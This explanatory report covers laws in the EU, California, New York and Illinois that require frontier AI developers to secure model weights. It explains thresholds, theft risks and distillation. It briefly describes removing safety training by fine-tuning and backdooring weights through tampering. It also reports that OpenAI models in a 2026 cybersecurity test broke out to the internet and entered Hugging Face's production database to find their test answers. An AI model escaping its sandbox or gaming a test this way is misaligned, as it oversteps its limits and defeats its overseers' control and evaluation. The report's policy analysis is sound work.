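# Legal requirements on frontier AI developers to secure their model weights

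## What model weights are and why the law protects them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Nearly everything the model can do depends on them, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted laws that require developers of the largest models to protect their weights. Most of these duties begin only once training has used more than a set amount of computing power. The US federal government has at various times added its own reporting orders, export controls and voluntary commitments.

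### Numbers in a very large file

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through dozens of layers, and predicts what text should come next. The weights, which the EU's Code of Practice calls parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* explains that weights set signal strength, so a high weight gives one piece of data more influence over the next step of the calculation. The weights are close to random before training. Training runs the model over an enormous body of data and adjusts each weight a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error. The developer sells access to the final weights.

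Developers also keep the architecture (the plan of the calculation), the training data and the source code secret. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled out the weights for two reasons. First, they are the product of expensive training, which cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids that expense. Second, weights are easier to guard. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and any of them can remember it, but nobody can memorise a few trillion numbers.

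Leading US developers rarely disclose the size of their weight files, so the best example is a model that anyone may download. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at four bits (half a byte) each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. An eight-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 parameters brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast; the remainder is probably parts of the model that Moonshot stores at higher precision. At sixteen bits per parameter, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

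A 1.56-terabyte file fits on one portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. RAND still considers the size an advantage for defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the leak of a short document.

### Where the copies sit

During training, the weights are held in the memory of a cluster of accelerator chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. The training software regularly saves snapshots, called checkpoints, to storage so that a crash does not lose weeks of work. Staff then make further copies for testing and for fine-tuning, which is additional training on selected data.

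The number of copies grows again when the developer starts to sell access, because every group of servers that answers customers' requests needs the weights. The weights are more exposed at this stage, called inference, than during training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, describes inference as spread over rented accelerators, shared data centres and widely separated sites, with the same checkpoint left unchanged across millions of requests. Many of these machines belong to a cloud company rather than the developer. Customers also expect the service to be online at all hours, so the developer cannot simply disconnect the servers. However, RAND points out that most uses do not require anyone to read the full weights, so a narrow interface that lets requests in and answers out is usually enough.

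Outside firms further increase the number of people with access to a developer's systems. In April 2026, a group of unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group gained only the use of the model, which is much less than a copy of its weights, but a weight thief would also look for the kind of contractor access that helped them.

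### What a thief gains

According to RAND, a person who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference to run it. They may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and inference is cheap compared with training. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would pay for about 200 million tokens, each about three quarters of a word. Even light use requires enough chips to hold the model. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty 80-gigabyte chips, but cloud companies rent such chips by the hour.

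The argument for a legal duty to secure model weights starts from the fact that a thief gets the model without the developer's safeguards. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, a developer that offers a model only through its own interface can monitor its use, change it, limit access to it or take it off the market. The developer also runs the filters that block dangerous requests, keeps the logs that reveal patterns of misuse and can close accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, adds that a thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies to deploy their models safely.

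The weights do carry one safeguard, the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but someone who can retrain the model can quickly remove it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed roughly one hundred training examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. Some of these experiments used models that are now old, but according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes still suffice.

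Researchers ran most of these tests on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and there is reason to think a stolen model would be worse. A developer who plans to publish can prepare for it. OpenAI, for instance, fine-tuned its own gpt-oss models for harmful purposes before release and reported that they stayed below its high-risk thresholds. A developer who never expected the weights to leave the building may have made no such preparation. (Access to weights is not strictly necessary for this attack, either. Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers. In that case, though, the developer could still shut the service.)

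Stolen weights are also hard to recover. A court can order a thief to delete a file, but nobody can verify that no duplicate exists. Hosting sites can take copies down, which stops casual users, but determined ones find the file elsewhere or have already stored it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this irreversibility, together with the ease of removing safeguards, as the reason misuse of open-weight models concerns every country. The same reasoning applies to a stolen model that someone posts online. Irreversibility also explains why the laws emphasize prevention, since punishing the thief afterward does not undo the harm.

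RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks began with people to whom the developer had given access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright theft as of December 2025. Thefts could still have gone unreported, because a competent intelligence service would not announce its success and the victim might not know.

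The size of the harm also depends on which models are already free to download. According to the same assessment, the best closed models in early 2026 were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. Someone who stole the weights of a leading closed model would therefore be some months ahead of anyone using an open-weight one. Whether that lead matters depends on what the newest closed models can do that open-weight models cannot.

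### Tampering

Theft leaves the original weights intact, but an intruder who can write to the storage could change the weights that the developer serves. A little fine-tuning might weaken the model's refusals or teach it to produce faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears. The altered model would then reach every customer through the official channel, under the developer's name. Reading through the file would not expose the change, because its several trillion numbers would look much like the originals.

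According to Nee, Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act expressly requires safeguards against tampering as well as theft and unauthorised access. RAND's study deals only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. There is little public evidence on tampering. The closest recent incident was in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out to the internet and reached the production database of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in search of the answers to their test. ThreatDown reported that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models. But an intruder with the same access and other aims would have been a serious matter, because much of the world downloads its models from the site.

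### Why not leave it to the companies

One objection to these laws is that companies already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights. *CloakLM* notes that for many companies the trained model is the whole product, and that a competitor who obtained it could offer it to customers at almost no extra cost. On this view, a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model hardly needs a law to make it protect the weights.

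The reply is that firms will spend on security, but not enough. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *AI Security Priorities* about the most demanding protection, the kind that might stop a hostile state. They argue that each further layer costs much more than the last, while the benefits go to society at large rather than to the company that pays.

Some invented figures show the mechanism. Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the firm $2 billion, the measure saves the firm $20 million a year on average, and a firm that looks only to its own accounts will decline it. If the same theft would cost everybody else another $10 billion, the average saving is $120 million and the measure is well worth buying. In general a firm buys protection when

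cost < (reduction in the chance of theft) × (the firm's own loss),

whereas the public interest calls for it whenever

cost < (reduction in the chance of theft) × (the firm's loss + everyone else's loss).

Without outside pressure, a developer won't buy a security measure that costs more than the losses it is expected to prevent for the firm, even if it costs less than the losses it is expected to prevent for society as a whole. The gap between those two amounts is widest for thefts that hurt the public far more than the firm. For example, a spy agency that secretly copies a model to plan cyberattacks may never take any customers from its developer.

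Nobody has measured the real quantities, so the argument shows that there is a shortfall but not how large it is. The public evidence is at least consistent with a shortfall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had publicly committed to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. Competition also discourages security, because a firm that slows its researchers with security checks may fall behind rivals that do not. A common legal minimum reduces that concern.

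A duty on companies may not be the whole answer. Gekker and colleagues put much of their emphasis on public money, shared facilities and intelligence that only governments hold, and a law cannot oblige a company to use classified warnings it has never received. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI developers and could gain from stricter rules. The paper discloses this interest. The economic argument does not depend on them, however, because it is the usual case for regulating any activity in which some of the harm from accidents falls on third parties.

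### Distillation, the route that locks do not close

A rival can reproduce much of what a model can do without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of requests to one model and trains another on the answers. The technique is common and often legitimate, for example when a company makes a smaller version of its own product.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory came out on 8 September 2026, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions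 of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread these requests across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, and got round regional bans by using a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Some requests aimed to extract the model's written reasoning, which is richer training material than an answer alone. The agencies also said Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

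The agencies say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two models were released after that period. The broader charge has other support. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. The White House science office made a similar finding in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats as the start of a federal response.

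A distiller collects the model's answers, which the developer sells, and does not take the weights themselves. Encrypted storage and strict access rules for staff therefore do not prevent distillation. In the advisory, the agencies instead want companies to detect suspicious accounts, alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with one another.

Distillation is more limited than theft. A thief who takes the weights permanently has the model itself, while distillation yields only an imitation. The imitator also needs a capable model of its own to train, the computing power to train it, and continued access to the original model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

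### Dates of the main legal texts

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which calls for reports on how developers protect weights; President Trump revokes it on 20 January 2025.
- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force; its duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025.
- 15 January 2025: the US Commerce Department publishes export controls on certain model weights; in May 2025 it announces that it will rescind the rule.
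- 10 July 2025: the European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, in effect from 1 January 2026.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027.
- 6 July 2026: Illinois's governor signs the AI Safety Measures Act, in effect from 1 January 2027.
- 2 August 2026: the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin.

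## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Whether a developer is legally required to secure its model weights depends on how much computation went into training, how much revenue its corporate group earns and where it offers the model. California, New York and Illinois apply all three tests. The EU AI Act has no revenue test and its compute threshold is a tenth of theirs, so it covers companies and models that the state laws do not.

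### Training compute

The state laws apply to frontier models, which are foundation models (general-purpose models adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (adjusting the weights to make behaviour that scores well on tasks more likely) or other material modification. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reprints the definition from SB 53.

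The EU duty applies to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

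The state laws therefore do not cover a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. In the EU, such a model is presumed to belong to the systemic-risk class, and a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can also qualify because of its capabilities.

### Working out the total

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

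The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction. The other four or so are used to calculate how to adjust the weights.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

That is nearly ten times the EU's line and 4% short of the states'. Now suppose the developer spends another 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning. The total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model in all three states. A compliance team that looked only at the main training run would get the wrong answer. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those, the formula takes the number in use and not the full count.)

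An auditor can check a calculated total of 9.6 × 10^25 operations against the hardware used. If the developer used 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and ran them at 40% of capacity on average, the cluster performed 10^19 useful operations per second. At that rate, the total would take 9.6 million seconds, or 111 days. If the rental bills show 200 days, the difference needs to be explained.

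When a model is close to the compute threshold, the method of counting operations can determine whether the law applies. Reinforcement learning uses much of its computation to generate the model's attempts and the rest to adjust the weights. Suppose the attempts took 7 × 10^24 of the 10^25 operations in the example. A developer that counted only the adjustments would arrive at a total of 9.9 × 10^25 and conclude that the state laws did not apply. The better reading includes the attempts, since reinforcement learning cannot run without them, but the definition does not state this explicitly. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are more explicit. They count the computation a developer spends on generating synthetic training data, and they accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate within 30%. SB 53 has no such margin, and a 30% error in the example could put the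 model on either side of 10^26.

Arithmetic operations count the same at any precision, but a developer using lower precision can reach the threshold sooner because chips handle 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts the speedup at 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin chips, against about two times on older ones. Two developers could therefore rent the same chips for the same number of days and end up on opposite sides of the threshold because they chose different number formats.

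### Building on an earlier model

In California, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model does not inherit that developer's computing total. The California Department of Technology quotes a separate definition of "frontier developer", under which the company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. Adding 10^25 operations to a downloaded model is not enough, even if the model's total then exceeds 10^26.

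The Commission's guidelines instead use a relative threshold. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

It is harder to decide whether distilled models are covered. A small model that a developer distils from its own large one owes much of its ability to the computation spent on the large one. SB 53's definition adds up the computation spent on a model and its predecessors, but a distilled model is usually a new model and not a modified version of the large one, so on the natural reading the large model's training does not count. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, expressly covered some distilled models, but its final definition follows California's.

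### When the status begins

Under California law, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it, even if it has not finished or sold anything. This is sensible for weight security because the checkpoints saved during a long training run are worth stealing well before the run ends.

The definition of "frontier model" fits that purpose less well because it refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, a checkpoint saved at 9.5 × 10^25 operations is not yet a frontier model, even though it would be nearly as useful to a thief as one saved just past the threshold. A cautious developer will treat the training run as covered from the first day.

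### Revenue

Only large frontier developers must describe in a frontier AI framework how they secure their model weights. A company that trains frontier models is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that first passes that figure during 2026 therefore becomes large on 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

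Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large technology group counts the whole group's revenue, including sales unrelated to AI. A start-up that sold the same group a minority stake for billions normally counts only its own revenue, because a minority stake does not usually give control. As a result, one laboratory can have the duty while an otherwise similar one does not.

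Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but falls below the revenue threshold still has some obligations, such as reporting critical safety incidents. It does not have to publish or follow a plan for securing its weights. The AI Act has no revenue threshold, so a company with no revenue can be the provider of a model with systemic risk.

### Territory

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Offering a model through an interface counts as placing it on the market, as does offering it for download. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it to deal with the AI Office.

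New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no clause on territory, but California's courts ordinarily presume that a state law does not govern conduct wholly outside the state. SB 53 would therefore apply only to a company with some link to California, such as staff, data centres or customers. These territorial limits make little practical difference to most developers, because anyone who sells a model across the United States should expect all three state laws to apply.

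Location matters more for a model that its developer keeps for internal use. A large company that trains such a model in California can be subject to the state's duty even if it offers the model to no one. The AI Act's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that the company uses only for research outside the EU.

### Leading models below 10^26

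The state threshold of 10^26 operations was meant to identify the most capable models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, used less than 10^26 operations in training. backslashN also quotes the detail that many used "considerably less", and reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The statutes count reinforcement learning too, so these models fall below the threshold even with it included.

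Most of the Claude models of 2026 are therefore not frontier models under the three states' laws, regardless of their capabilities. Anthropic itself is still covered. It published a framework under SB 53 in December 2025, and Kaplan said only that "most" models fall below the threshold, without saying which might exceed it. Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 operations, while several earlier Opus models used less.

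A company that counts as a large frontier developer because of its biggest models may also have smaller ones. SB 53 requires a framework only for frontier models, so the framework need not cover the weights of the others, even if one of them is nearly as capable. In practice those weights may get some of the same protection, because security staff tend to protect a whole storage system and not a single file. The developer may also choose to apply its framework to every model. Since SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, a regulator could then argue that the framework is binding for the smaller models too. But the law does not stop the developer from writing a narrower framework and keeping its smaller models on a less secure system.

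A company whose models all stay below 10^26 is not a frontier developer and has no weight-security duties under the three states' laws, even if it earns $50 billion a year.

The disclosure changes less in the EU. A model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, including any of the mixed developer's, is still within the presumption. The Commission would have to rely on the model's capabilities instead only if "considerably less" means less than 10^25 FLOP.

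The table applies the tests to some invented developers, all of which sell their models in the three states and the EU.

| Training compute | Group revenue | State weight-security duty | EU security duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model at 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| One model at 2 × 10^26, another at 6 × 10^25 | $2 billion | For the larger model only | For both models |
| One model at 6 × 10^25 | $2 billion | No | Yes |
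| One model at 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | No | Yes |
| One model at 8 × 10^24 | Any | No | Only if its capabilities or impact qualify |

Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, and in 2026 this effect was strong enough to keep leading models under SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, had warned that cheaper computing and continued investment could instead push more and more models above that threshold. That may still happen.

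Nesov's figures illustrate the pace, though they are one outsider's guesses. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer could build its equal with 10^26 operations, which is the states' threshold. Another threefold improvement would reduce the compute needed to about 3.3 × 10^25. The new model would be as dangerous as the original if stolen, but no state law would require its developer to secure it.

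### Whether to bind only the largest firms

Supporters usually defend the revenue test as proportionate. A company needs specialist staff and round-the-clock monitoring to hold off serious attackers, and these cost much the same whatever its size. That expense could drive small developers out of the market and leave it to the incumbents. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues more generally that overly broad definitions put needless rules on relatively benign models.

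Amendments to SB 53 narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' objections, according to a September 2025 committee analysis for the California Assembly. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

The objection is that a stolen model is equally dangerous whatever the turnover of the company that trained it. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may well prefer to steal from a company with a small security team. California's legislature accepted part of this objection but put off the question of smaller developers. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, another law firm's guide, also highlights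 this provision.

The economic argument for regulation is, if anything, stronger for small firms, because they have less reason to act on their own. In the earlier example, a security measure costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. A small developer that would lose $200 million in a theft would save only $2 million a year on average by buying it. That is 4% of the cost, compared with 40% for the large firm in that example. If everyone else would lose $10 billion in the theft, the measure would save the public $100 million a year on average, so it would still be worth its price to society.

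This also shows why a legal duty without support might bankrupt it. One answer is to share the cost, for instance through the public money and shared facilities that Gekker and colleagues favour.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a frontier developer can afford. With the same chips as in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, one training run costs nearly $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A company that can pay this without much revenue has rich investors, and it could spend some of their money on security. The proportionality argument is much more persuasive for a university group or a ten-person start-up, but hardly any of those will train a model above 10^26 operations, so the compute threshold already excludes nearly all of them.

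### What the EU Code relaxes for small firms

The EU's threshold is low enough for small firms to reach. At the same prices, 10^25 FLOP cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The Code of Practice therefore makes some allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, which EU law defines as having fewer than 250 staff and at most €50 million in turnover or €43 million in total assets. It makes the same allowances for "small mid-caps", a newer category for companies with fewer than 750 staff and at most €150 million in turnover or €129 million in total assets.

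The allowances for small firms mostly concern reporting and support. Under the Code, providers must send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of a model with systemic risk before putting it on the market. Small firms may make this report less detailed, to the extent their size and capacity require. They may also ask the AI Office for support with some of the Code's model evaluation requirements. More generally, the Code allows them simpler ways to comply, including exemption from some reporting.

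The Code's security commitment contains no allowance for small firms. A firm of forty people that signs the Code must state which attackers it means to stop and protect its weights accordingly, just as a large company must. The only exemption is for models weaker than an existing open-weight model, regardless of the firm's size. A small firm that declines to sign is still bound by the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity from every provider of a model with systemic risk.

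This arrangement is better for preventing theft than the states' exemption, because it reduces small firms' paperwork without reducing their security. Its weakness is that it doesn't make that security any less expensive. The AI Office can offer small providers advice, but they still have to pay for a secure data centre.

### California's review of its definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider comparable thresholds elsewhere and adopt a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. It must also consider whether a company can tell before training if the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can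 verify the result.

The department can only recommend changes to the definition of a covered developer, so any change needs a new statute. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but according to the California Assembly analysis, an amendment replaced that power with the yearly report. A change in California would not automatically change the definitions in New York and Illinois.

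The department accepted comments for its first review only until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed when last checked in August 2026. The department has less than a month to take account of the disclosure, which is the best evidence so far that the 10^26 threshold misses leading models.

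Compute does well on some of the statutory criteria, because a developer can predict the total when it plans a training run, and the test is a single number. But outsiders cannot easily verify the total. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. For example, Nesov, a careful outsider, estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, which wrongly placed them above the threshold. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the estimate to around a quarter of that.

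Lowering the states' threshold to 10^25 would match the EU's and cover most of the missing models for now, but training methods will keep improving. It would also cover more developers, although the revenue test would still exclude the small ones.

A measure of capability would stay useful longer but would be harder to apply in advance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan agrees that loss helps to forecast a model's strength, but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A legal test based on loss alone could therefore miss a model that became dangerous late in training. Developers would also have to measure loss on the same text for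 the results to be comparable.

California may change the revenue test sooner. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations from a review that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered in September. They include state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A narrower proposal would make a company a large frontier developer if it spends heavily on AI research and development, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, welcomed that proposal in comments collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

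A spending test would cover a rich start-up with few sales, and an accountant could verify the spending from the company's books. It would not help with a model below 10^26, because only a frontier developer can qualify as a large frontier developer. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to build on the recommendations, but the $500 million test remains in force until the legislature acts.

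### Designation in the EU

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the European Commission may designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark performance, degree of autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

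The Commission can designate individual models that were trained efficiently enough to fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a developer matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the Commission could bring its model under the security duty based on the model's capabilities. The Commission may also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation to which the European Parliament and the member states can object. The AI Act lists improvements in algorithms as a reason for changing the threshold.

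Designation is slower than a fixed threshold, however, because the Commission first has to learn about the model and assess it. A thief may have copied the weights by then. The provider can also ask for a reassessment six months or more after the decision, if it has new and detailed reasons to think the model no longer poses a systemic risk.

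## Reading the security duty in state and EU law

None of these state and EU texts sets a technical standard for how well a developer must protect its weights, and they word the duty in three ways. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act as first signed called for "reasonable" protections. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act require developers to publish a description of their practices and comply with it. The EU AI Act requires an "adequate level" of protection.

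| Text | Operative words | Yardstick for the developer's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "reasonable" protections, "appropriate in light of the risks" | What a careful developer would do |
| RAISE Act as first signed | A protocol describing "reasonable" protections | What a careful developer would do, and the protocol itself |
| SB 53 and the Illinois act | "describes how" the developer "approaches" security; "comply with" | The developer's own framework |
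| RAISE Act as amended | "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" security; "comply with" | The developer's own framework, which must be detailed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | The risk that the model poses |

### Reasonable protections

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to put "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before training. The protections would have had to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, and to suit the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats" (most obviously state intelligence services). The bill defined these threats as adversaries with sophisticated expertise and significant resources who combine several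 routes of attack, such as hacking, physical entry and deception.

In American negligence law, courts decide whether conduct was "reasonable" by asking what a careful person would have done in the defendant's position. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a person must take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The $50 million security measure in the earlier example passes this test because it prevents more than $50 million in expected harm to others. A developer that refused to buy it would probably have acted unreasonably, even though the purchase would lose the firm money.

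Showing that the rest of the industry was lax would not have been a complete defence either. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found two tugboats at fault for sailing without working radios, although few other tugs carried them. Regulators can also define "reasonable" more precisely. In 2016 California's Attorney General named a published list of twenty security controls as the minimum for reasonable protection of personal data.

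*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that SB 1047 asked for the impossible because no company can keep out a patient and dedicated adversary. It also said that the auditors the bill required would give attackers a way in, and that security vendors would escape blame through their licence terms. Commenters replied that the bill would punish a developer for lacking appropriate protections, not for being hacked. They were right about the text, since the version that passed contains the word "reasonable", and the post quoted the clause without it.

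The post argues more convincingly that investigators, with hindsight, will almost certainly blame the developer after a break-in. A developer also can't know in advance exactly what security a court will consider adequate. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce.

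The governor vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). In his message, he did not criticise the security clause, and he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols.

New York then enacted a similar requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to write and implement a protocol describing "reasonable" cybersecurity protections that, if successfully implemented, would "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". A court would have asked whether the protections were reasonable and whether the developer had implemented them. But developers did not need to have the protocol in place until they were about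 to deploy a model, and deployment included most internal use but not training or testing. The act therefore did not protect checkpoints from the first day of a training run, as SB 1047 would have.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to replace it. The replacement dropped the word "reasonable", which for weight security was much more than a clarification, although the signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reprints, describes the changes as "clarifications". The original was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after signing, and Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March, so on a literal count New York had a reasonableness standard for eight days.

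### Keeping one's own promises

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. A regulator would check whether the company followed its framework, but no clause expressly requires the practices in it to be good.

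The legislature seems to have intended this. In its findings, it gave greater transparency as the aim and added that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections contain no general duty of care. A California Assembly committee analysis likewise described an earlier draft's clause on the ability to shut down a model as only a disclosure requirement, unlike its counterpart in SB 1047.

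Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, have equally dangerous models. In its framework, Alder promises to encrypt stored weights and limit access to employees who need it, and it does both. A criminal gang still copies the weights through a weakness that ordinary monitoring would have caught. Birch promises defences that can stop a hostile state, including approval by two people for every copy of the weights. Its security is far better than Alder's, but during a busy month its engineers skip the second approval. Nobody steals Birch's weights, but Birch has breached its framework and Alder has not.

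This gives companies a reason to promise less. A careful lawyer would tell Birch to write "we aim to" instead of "we will", or not to mention the hostile state. Birch may also weaken its promise later if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

But Alder's framework must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If other leading developers closely monitor their weight storage, Alder has to address that practice publicly. A sentence saying that Alder considered and rejected the practice might be enough, though, since rejecting it is also an approach.

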